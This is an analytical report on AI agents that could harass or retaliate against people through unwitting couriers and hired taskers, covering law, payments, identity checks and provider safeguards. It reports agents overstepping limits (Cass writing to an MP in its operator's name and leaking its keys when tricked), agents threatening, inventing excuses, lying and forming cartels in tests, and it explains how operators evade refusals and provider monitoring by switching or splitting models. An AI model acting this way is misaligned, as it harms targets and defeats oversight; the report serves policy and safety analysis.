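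Two months after the London fire, a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius, Lithuania. Prosecutors said the organisers had promised him about €10,000 and that he received a used BMW. A court later jailed him for more than three years. That July, parcels containing incendiary devices, sent from Vilnius, caught fire at or near courier depots in Germany, Poland and Britain. The courier staff had handled them as ordinary freight, just as the pizza drivers had treated their orders as ordinary deliveries.

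Figures on the wider campaign are incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted three Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though not all of them relied on recruits from messaging apps. Ukraine's security service said in 2025 that it had detained more than 700 people over about a year for sabotage and similar crimes, roughly a quarter of them minors. Failure and arrest rates can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many people received an offer, ignored it, or took the money and did nothing.

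#### What an agent would still lack

The organisers needed money, a way to send messages and enough patience to keep replacing recruits. An agent can send messages in any language, keep dozens of conversations going and continue when most people do not reply. It could also copy the practice of starting with small jobs, since that requires only a record of who completed the last one.

A state's money and protection are harder for an agent to copy. A state can promise €10,000 and write off the loss, while a typical agent can spend only what its operator has put on a card. The people behind the Telegram accounts may also be in a country that will never extradite them. An operator in Ohio or Leicestershire lacks that protection, as did Earl, the organiser the police could reach.

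Recruits for arson must also accept that they are committing a crime, so fewer people will agree and those who do will charge more. Retaliation against a gatekeeper rarely needs anything so extreme, since a $25 delivery may be enough to frighten someone.

### Krook's responsibility gap

When a courier unknowingly delivers a threat, courts have to decide who committed the offence. Krook's 2026 paper examines this problem, mainly under English law. Most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and these may belong to different people. In such cases, the doctrine of the innocent agent treats someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as having committed it directly.

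Krook's example is the old case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although he had not given the child the apple himself. His wife was not guilty because she did not know about the poison.

The doctrine moves responsibility up the chain to whoever knew the purpose. If that is an AI agent, the chain ends at software, which a court cannot convict because it is not a legal person and has no guilty mind in law. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

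Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios. In the first, an operator gives a lawful instruction, such as to make lots of money, and the agent goes beyond it by setting up a pyramid scheme and hiring people to run the meetings. In the second, nobody can identify the operator, so a tasker may be the only person the police can find. He thinks this would give the police a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. In the third, a team of agents passes instructions down several levels, and each tasker knows as little as a member of a terrorist cell.

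He also analyses an operator who deliberately orders a crime and a group of operators who share an agent. His conclusions for the people and companies involved follow.

| Scenario | Operator liable? | Developer liable? | Tasker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful instruction | No | No | If they knew |
| Operator orders the crime | Yes | Possibly, for negligence | If they knew |
| Nobody can identify the operator | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
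| Group of operators | Depends on intent | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Counting the agent as a fourth party in each scenario gives 20 outcomes. Krook finds clear liability in one, conditional liability in 10 and none in nine. That count exaggerates the gap, because five of the nine are the agent itself, which nobody expected to be liable. Another is the unidentified operator, whom the law might well cover if the police found them. A victim also needs only one liable party in each scenario, so the totals are a poor guide to how often nobody would be liable for the harm.

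The first scenario has the most serious gap. If the operator asked for something lawful, the developer did not foresee the crime, and no tasker knew about it, then nobody had a guilty mind. This could happen if an agent retaliated unprompted and sent a courier to a maintainer's home.

#### Strict liability and its critics

Krook mainly proposes strict liability, which holds someone responsible without proof that they intended the harm or were careless. He would apply it to operators and taskers where the risk is common knowledge, and to developers where their agents endanger society as a whole. He also suggests a new offence of deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards.

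One of Krook's models is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible if it escapes and hurts someone. An operator would similarly be responsible for an agent known to be dangerous, though Krook concedes that the operator might avoid liability if the agent had never behaved dangerously before. The Act requires keepers to pay compensation rather than convicting them of a crime. Compensation may be what a frightened gatekeeper needs most, but it is a more modest reform than creating criminal offences.

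Strict liability is harder to defend for taskers. A driver with 20 deliveries to make cannot investigate each customer, and RentAHuman's labels gave workers almost no indication that a customer might be software. Krook expects courts may instead require reasonable care, so that a tasker who accepted a huge unexplained money transfer would be negligent. That seems fairer, because taskers would have to notice obvious warning signs but not guarantee that every errand is innocent.

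Other lawyers would put more of the burden on the agent. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor discuss a system of penalties for AI agents, separate from criminal law. Krook objects that an operator could start again with a new account. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that follow the law. Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose grouping an operator's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could hold money and pay fines. This would give victims an entity to sue, but an operator planning to harass people would have good reason not to register.

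### Offences that already apply

Existing law covers more of this conduct than Krook's scenarios suggest. He writes that people who help with a planned crime are generally immune if it never takes place, and cites a Law Commission report from 2006. Parliament acted on that report in the Serious Crime Act 2007, which made it an offence to encourage or assist a crime intentionally, or believing that it will happen, even if nobody commits it. An operator who told an agent to arrange an assault could therefore be guilty even if every tasker refused.

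Krook overstates the law's reach when he says that an operator can be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016) and held that foresight is only evidence of intent. An operator who realised that an agent might go too far, but did not want it to, is therefore harder to convict than Krook suggests.

A tasker who suspected the purpose of a job has a weaker defence than one who had no idea. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided terrorists to a pub without knowing what kind of attack they planned, because he expected one of several crimes and they committed one of them. Courts can also treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. A tasker who realises that an errand is meant to terrify the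 person at the door cannot rely on the excuse that they never asked who wanted it done.

A tasker who thinks a job is odd but photographs a house anyway has probably committed no crime, because unease alone is usually not enough for a conviction. But if the job is itself a crime, such as arson, the person who carries it out is guilty whether or not they know who ordered it.

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 may be the most useful English law against repeated intimidation. It covers a course of conduct, which against one person means at least two incidents, and applies to anyone who knows or ought to know that the conduct amounts to harassment. An operator who ignored complaints and left an agent running might meet the "ought to know" test without having intended harm. A court would still have to decide whether conduct the operator never ordered counts as the operator's own.

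US federal law has its own version of the innocent-agent doctrine, which punishes anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the instigator had done it directly. The federal stalking statute covers harassment by post or online but requires intent to harm, harass or intimidate. Both could apply to an operator who ordered a campaign of deliveries, though probably not to one who was only careless.

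### Whether hired people act as a brake

People can stop a plan that software would carry out. A courier can refuse a parcel, a tasker can report a strange request, and either can ask a question the customer struggles to answer. In 2025 a young man in Rivne, Ukraine, told reporters he had accepted a job over Telegram to spray paint near a police station. He looked inside the bag he had been given, found what appeared to be a bomb and alerted the police. Taskers have a reason to check when their own safety or liberty is at stake.

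That protection depends on the person noticing that something is wrong. The pizza drivers had nothing to report, and Usman had every reason to think he was buying a keyboard. Splitting up a job can hide its purpose in the same way. Krook gives the example of a terrorist plot in which five people each do one legal task: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding the location of a sporting event, or buying tickets to it.

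Splitting a job also creates more chances for it to fail. Suppose a person who sees the whole plan has a 50% chance of refusing and, if they accept, a 70% chance of finishing the job. The plan then succeeds 35% of the time. Now suppose an agent divides the job among five people, each with a 5% chance of refusing and the same 70% chance of finishing if they accept. The chance that at least one person would refuse falls to 23%, but the chance that all five finish is 13%.

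These numbers are invented, and an agent could repost any part that nobody completed, but each new tasker might notice a pattern. Human judgement is therefore a real obstacle to elaborate plans, which need many people to be both reliable and incurious. It offers little protection against a single delivery, which can frighten the target without making the courier suspicious.

### What unwitting people add to an agent's reach

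Muse arranged a visit without a human writing or approving any of its messages, so an agent can use this channel on its own. But Muse had Robb's permission to use his account, and no agent is known to have sent a buyer or a delivery to someone as retaliation.

The people who carry out these errands, like hired taskers, need no authority over the target. Learning that software sent them would only partly reassure the target, because someone came to the door and the address is evidently known.

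An agent saves little time on a single delivery, because a person can order a pizza by phone in five minutes. Its advantage grows with the number of targets and with tactics that require conversation, such as keeping a buyer interested until they arrive. The target may spend days talking to the police, warning relatives and wondering whether the next visitor will be dangerous.

The agent still needs the target's address and an account with a shop or marketplace, which keeps records even if the courier knows nothing about the retaliation. The people who sent pizzas to judges appear to have gone publicly unidentified for at least a year despite a federal investigation, but an operator who put their own card on the agent's account would be much easier to find.

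## The accounts, money and human operators an agent depends on

An agent can publish a single blog post with one account and a few minutes of computing, but a campaign that lasts for weeks and reaches someone's job or home takes more resources, which the operator usually has to supply. An operator who doesn't give the agent a bank card leaves fewer traces, but the agent then can't pay for a delivery, a court fee or an errand.

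| What the agent needs | How it usually gets it | Who checks | What happens if it loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | From its operator, a mail company or a server it runs | Mail companies | New messages stop, but delivered ones remain |
| Phone number | From its operator or an internet phone service | Phone companies | It cannot receive login codes by text |
| Verified identity | From its operator | Banks, courts, government services | Formal requests stall |
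| Money | A card or wallet that its operator funds | Payment companies and banks | It cannot buy anything or hire anyone |
| Memory | Files on its operator's computer or server | Usually nobody | It loses track of the dispute |
| Permission to keep running | From its operator, who pays for the model | The model's provider | It stops |

### Email accounts and identity checks

An email address is the easiest of these to get. Tenner, one of the self-described agents that wrote to Schneier, said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 without borrowing its operator's identity or forging documents. It set up a mail server on a rented machine without a domain name, card or phone number, and the receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages.

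Tenner had more trouble opening accounts on other people's websites. Captchas, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, stopped it at several social networks. GitHub refused its internet address because the address belonged to a data centre, and a forum deleted one of its posts because the account was less than a week old. Payment companies would have taken two days to pay out, too slow for its deadline. In 20 hours nobody asked it to prove its identity, because something else always stopped it first. These claims are unverified, and when a reader suggested that a person might have written the email, Schneier replied "Possibly".

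Such barriers sometimes fail. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) records a claim, based on Reddit screenshots, that OpenAI's agent had ticked a box to confirm it was not a robot. Some websites now try to trick bots into revealing themselves instead. A second agent that wrote to Schneier said it had read the sign-up forms of 257 servers on the discussion network Lemmy and found eight with instructions meant only for bots. The largest server's form tells any bot to ignore the questions and add 24 to 24, which exposes an agent that obeys but would not catch a more careful one.

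Agents have more trouble with services that check identity. Loosemore (2026), in *User research with AI Agents to disprove a hypothesis*, asked several personal agents what they would want from a government service for changing an address. They asked to log in for their users through GOV.UK One Login, the British government's identity system, which does not allow this. Their answers identify what the agents lack, but are weak evidence of anything else. For now, these agents search their user's email for messages from public bodies and then contact each body separately.

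### Cards and wallets for agents

Payment companies now offer accounts designed for agents, and the main difference between them is whether a person has to approve each purchase.

The payment company Stripe requires customers to approve an agent's spending requests, according to its *Enable agents to spend*. The agent submits the amount, the seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters, and the customer has 30 minutes to approve the request on a phone or website. Once the customer approves, the agent receives a card number that works once, so it never handles the customer's real one. If the price goes up, the customer must approve the purchase again. Stripe can also require customers to verify their identity. An account may have limits per purchase, per day and per 30 days, although some accounts have no limit. The service is open to customers in the United States and Canada.

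Requiring approval makes it hard for an agent to order something without its operator knowing. Nous Research's *Stripe Link CLI Skill* states that the company's Hermes agent cannot approve its own spending. But the agent writes the explanation that the operator reads, and a bouquet for a stranger looks much like one for a friend. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* also says the company plans to let people choose when an agent may spend without approval.

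Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, already allows that. Its wallet holds stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. An agent can open one with a code sent by email, and Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* puts the set-up time at under two minutes. The agent can then spend without a person approving each transaction, as The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* reported. The operator can cap spending per session and per transaction, and Coinbase blocks transfers to anyone on US sanctions lists. Neither control would stop a $25 payment for an errand at a maintainer's house. A more practical obstacle is that few florists or courts accept stablecoins, though RentAHuman can pay its workers through a cryptocurrency wallet.

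Some people have given an agent their banking password. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks including JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were blocking agents that logged in this way, after some appeared to go beyond their instructions. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Five large British banks have imposed similar restrictions, though Lloyds said it had found no agents in its customers' accounts. These blocks would not stop an agent from using a card its operator had saved on a shopping site.

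The rules on who pays when a payment goes wrong concern the customer and the bank. Under UK law, a customer who authenticates a payment is ordinarily bound by it, even if an AI system chose the goods (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). In the United States, a group of researchers argue that nobody currently has to compensate a user whose agent misreads an instruction and loses their money (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). Someone who receives a frightening delivery is not a party to the payment, so refund rules don't help them. The operator's approval of the payment could still help the recipient in court, as evidence that the operator agreed to the order.

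### Hannah Fry's agent, Cass

Hannah Fry, a mathematician at Cambridge University, and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent using OpenClaw. They gave it email, social media, a payment card and about two weeks, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026). The agent named itself Cass, after Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Fry released a video about it, which the blog post *Hannah Fry tries an AI agent* (2026) dates to May.

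They began by asking Cass to report a pothole in Greenwich, in south-east London. Cass found the right address and complained to the council. It then wrote to Fry's member of parliament, which nobody had asked it to do, and signed the letter from both itself and Fry. In *Why AI Agents Are Either the Best or Worst Thing*, Twyman quotes Fry's narration, in which she is surprised that Cass used her real name. Highload's *Агент OpenClaw отримав кредитну картку* adds that the letter gave Cass's email address, so a reply might have gone to the agent rather than to Fry.

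The name mattered because British MPs generally deal only with people who live in their constituency. Cass had used a real constituent's name to escalate a complaint, and the operator found out afterwards. An agent with a grievance against an official could do the same, and the official's superiors would think the complaint came from the operator.

Cass was much worse at handling money. When Fry and Maginnis asked it to buy 50 paperclips, it found a cheap offer but used more than $100 of computing trying and failing to get past the seller's checks against bots. It then designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop without anyone showing it how. The team told Cass it would be switched off and its memory wiped unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass sold nothing, though it posted on social media, pitched the Science Museum and told a newspaper's technology editor about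 its deadline. One viewer, commenting on Schneier's blog, recalled about 200 emails.

In the last test, the team introduced Cass to "George" in a WhatsApp group and told it not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry, using another phone number. When he claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it, Cass gave him its passwords and the keys to its accounts, then posted them on a public website.

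Fry and Maginnis set the tasks, supplied the card and invented the deadline, so Cass's actions are not evidence of an agent forming its own aims. They apparently did not review Cass's messages before it sent them. Fry observed that people were now being paid to deal with the emails about the pothole.

The leak also suggests that an agent can easily lose control of its accounts. Shapira et al. (2026) found something similar when they gave six agents email accounts and lasting file storage for two weeks and had twenty researchers interact with them, some posing as the agents' owners. They report ten vulnerabilities and six cases in which agents behaved safely. A target who can write to a hostile agent might therefore be able to trick it into revealing who runs it. Few targets would think to try this, and it is unlikely to work if the operator has kept their own details from the agent.

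### Persistence over weeks

Mika's harasser kept going for four years, but a language model retains nothing between sessions unless other software saves it. OpenClaw and similar programs save notes to files and reload them later, and a timer can start the next session. The only record of an agent's quarrel with someone may be a line in one of those files, and the quarrel ends if a later summary omits that line.

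Agents can run for months. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes a physician-scientist who used one for 115 days, with lasting memory and scheduled routines, although the researcher was there to direct it. An agent that keeps running may still get little done. On day 184 of an experiment by AI Digest, Grok 4, a 2025 model, spent a whole session trying to delete one letter from the subject line of an email.

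Matilda Glynn-Henley, an independent AI safety researcher, ran the test closest to a long dispute. She gave six newer agents the nearly impossible task of recovering £350 for a cancelled train after the claims deadline had passed. The fictional customer told them to try everything and said she would do nothing herself. The agents had up to 12 simulated weeks. Glynn-Henley intercepted their messages so none reached real people, and another model wrote the replies.

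TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reported that Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one MP's office. Muse Spark 1.3 was the only agent to write in all 12 weeks. Claude Fable 5.1 found an email about the illness of the customer's mother, told five organisations about the illness and wrongly gave it as the reason for the late claim. Three agents threatened to sue. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages and threatened nobody.

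The AI agents failed to recover the customer's train ticket refund. They sent 152 messages to her bank, which wanted to confirm her identity and never opened a dispute. The agents had no access to text messages, according to IT之家's *研究人员让 6 款 AI 智能体尝试“追回火车票退款”*, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made up excuses, such as that the customer was abroad or somewhere remote without a signal.

These agents kept going after repeated refusals, as a vindictive person might, but the system automatically prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) reports this prompting. Each model also had only one run, and the fast simulated replies may have encouraged the agents to send more messages. The test is good evidence that an agent will pursue a complaint for weeks if something keeps restarting it, but little evidence of whether it would resume on its own.

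Longer simulations have the same limitation. AI Engineer (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending business for 365 simulated days and is scored on its final bank balance. Agents formed price cartels and lied to make money, so they could keep pursuing one goal, but the program kept giving them another turn. *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer* (Jacobs) reports that eight models lost money on average by betting over a simulated football season, and one went bankrupt. Ross Taylor, who co-wrote the study, said that researchers had done little to measure AI over long periods.

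Measurements of task length do not show whether an agent can sustain a harassment campaign. The best-known estimates, from METR, give the longest task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. A model may finish an eight-hour task in minutes, and it works on a single assignment that somebody else has started. A harassment campaign consists mostly of short tasks, such as writing a letter, that models have been able to do for years. The difficult part is returning to those tasks a month later, which METR does not measure.

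The matplotlib agent moved on to other projects after its attack, and there is no clear case of an agent resuming a dispute weeks later without prompting. An operator could easily prompt an agent to do this by adding a line to its notes and setting a timer, but it would then be harder to blame the software because the operator would have decided to continue. Persistence also costs money because providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. Grok's 187 messages used up an allowance of 40 million tokens.

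### Refusals and provider monitoring

A model may refuse to write a threatening letter, and the company that runs it may close the operator's account. Developers usually test refusals with openly harmful requests, such as help with harassing a named person. But an agent can also retaliate through tasks that honest users ask for, such as complaining to an employer, finding out where someone works or ordering flowers.

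Agents that control a browser seem to refuse less than chatbots. hCaptcha, which sells captchas, gave such agents tasks that included resetting someone else's password and evading limits on a website.

| Agent | Abusive tasks it completed |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 16 of 19 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 of 18 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14 of 16 |

hCaptcha profits from worry about bots, and its examples concern websites rather than attacks on people. Even so, the same companies' chatbots refused when Dupré asked them for a home address, so a refusal in conversation is not a reliable guide to what an agent will do with tools.

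Refusals offer even less protection when an operator can switch between providers. Suppose an operator can choose among five models, and each has a 90% chance of refusing a particular request, independently of the others. The chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real models probably refuse many of the same requests, so 41% may be too high for five commercial models. But the operator can also download an open-weight model, which no provider can switch off, and retry the request as often as they like.

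The new model can read the old one's notes and continue its work, but it may behave differently. In the refund test, Opus sent eight messages and Grok sent 187. Single runs can't establish which model is more aggressive, but an operator who wanted persistence could try several models and keep the one that wrote the most.

Monitoring by providers has a similar weakness. The matplotlib operator spread the agent's work over several companies so that none could see all of it. One provider might then see a search for somebody's employer and another a politely worded complaint, neither of which would cause alarm. Refusals and monitoring are therefore most useful when an agent starts to retaliate unprompted and its operator is using one well-guarded model. They are much less useful against an operator who wants the agent to retaliate.

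### Suing the operator

A person who retaliates risks losing their job, savings and liberty. An agent has none of these, so deterrence has to target its operator. Prosecutors usually have to prove what the operator knew or intended, but some civil claims require less. In the United States, a private individual who sues for defamation generally has to show that the defendant was at least negligent. In England, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 makes harassment a crime and also allows victims to claim damages.

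A court would probably refuse to treat an agent as separate from its operator, even if the operator argued that the software wrote the attack and nobody read it. Air Canada made a similar argument in 2024, after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned what Air Canada had told its own customer.

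Liability for negligence is harder to predict. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist who received the accusation had not believed it. An operator whose agent writes to an employer under an invented name gives the employer no such warning. A court might ask whether a careful person would let an agent write about real people unsupervised.

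All of this depends on finding the operator. In the United States, someone who does not know whom to sue can often file against a "John Doe" and ask the court for subpoenas to the companies that hold the account records. Because anonymous speech has legal protection, many courts first require evidence that the claim is sound. English courts can make similar orders. Defamation claims usually expire soon, after one year in England and in many US states, and companies may delete the records before then. A target could spend thousands of dollars identifying the operator, only to find that they live abroad or have no money.

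The threat of a lawsuit therefore affects some operators much more than others. A company such as Meta or Andon Labs is easy to find and has a lot to lose, so it has good reason to restrain its agents. A hobbyist with a disposable email address has much less to fear, and the matplotlib operator apologised without giving a name.

### Identifiers and registration

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that people dealing with the instance could use to look up information about it. One of their reasons was that investigators may not know whom to investigate after an incident. A registry could link the identifier to an operator and reveal the name only to a court, which would protect operators who have a good reason to stay anonymous.

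Britain's financial regulator is working on rules for AI agents that make financial transactions. *HSBC dahil 5 dev bankadan kritik karar! Yapay zekaya hesap erişimi yasaklandı*, a Turkish news report, describes discussions about how to verify an agent's identity, how much authority a user can give it, and who is liable for its transactions.

A strong objection to voluntary registration is that the people most likely to misuse agents will not register them. An operator can run an open-weight model on a rented machine and leave the identifier off. The objection is weaker where the recipient can require an identifier, as a bank or a court's filing system could, because it would reject unregistered agents.

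Email has no such point of control. A personnel manager who receives a letter without an identifier will assume a person wrote it, because people have always written letters without one. Requiring everyone to prove they are human would fix this, but it would deter honest anonymous complainants, as identity checks on complaint forms do.

Websites could give operators a reason to label their agents by allowing limited access to agents that identify themselves and blocking the rest. Tenner stated in the first line of everything it posted that it was an AI, and said that sites blocked it just as they would have blocked a bot that hid the fact. Rewarding disclosure would help more with careless operators than with malicious ones.

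### The tightest constraint

A verified human identity is the hardest of these requirements for an agent to meet today. An email address can be free, memory can be a text file, and a stablecoin wallet can pay for an errand without anybody's approval. An operator can replace a model that refuses. But an agent cannot be the customer a bank asks to speak to or the plaintiff who signs a court form. It has to either use a real person's identity, as Cass used Fry's, which leads investigators to that person, or invent one, which works only if nobody checks.

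Identity checks protect people only where someone asks for identification. Banks and courts usually do, but most employers and many complaint forms do not. The strongest constraint on an agent sending an accusing letter is an operator who is paying attention and willing to switch it off.
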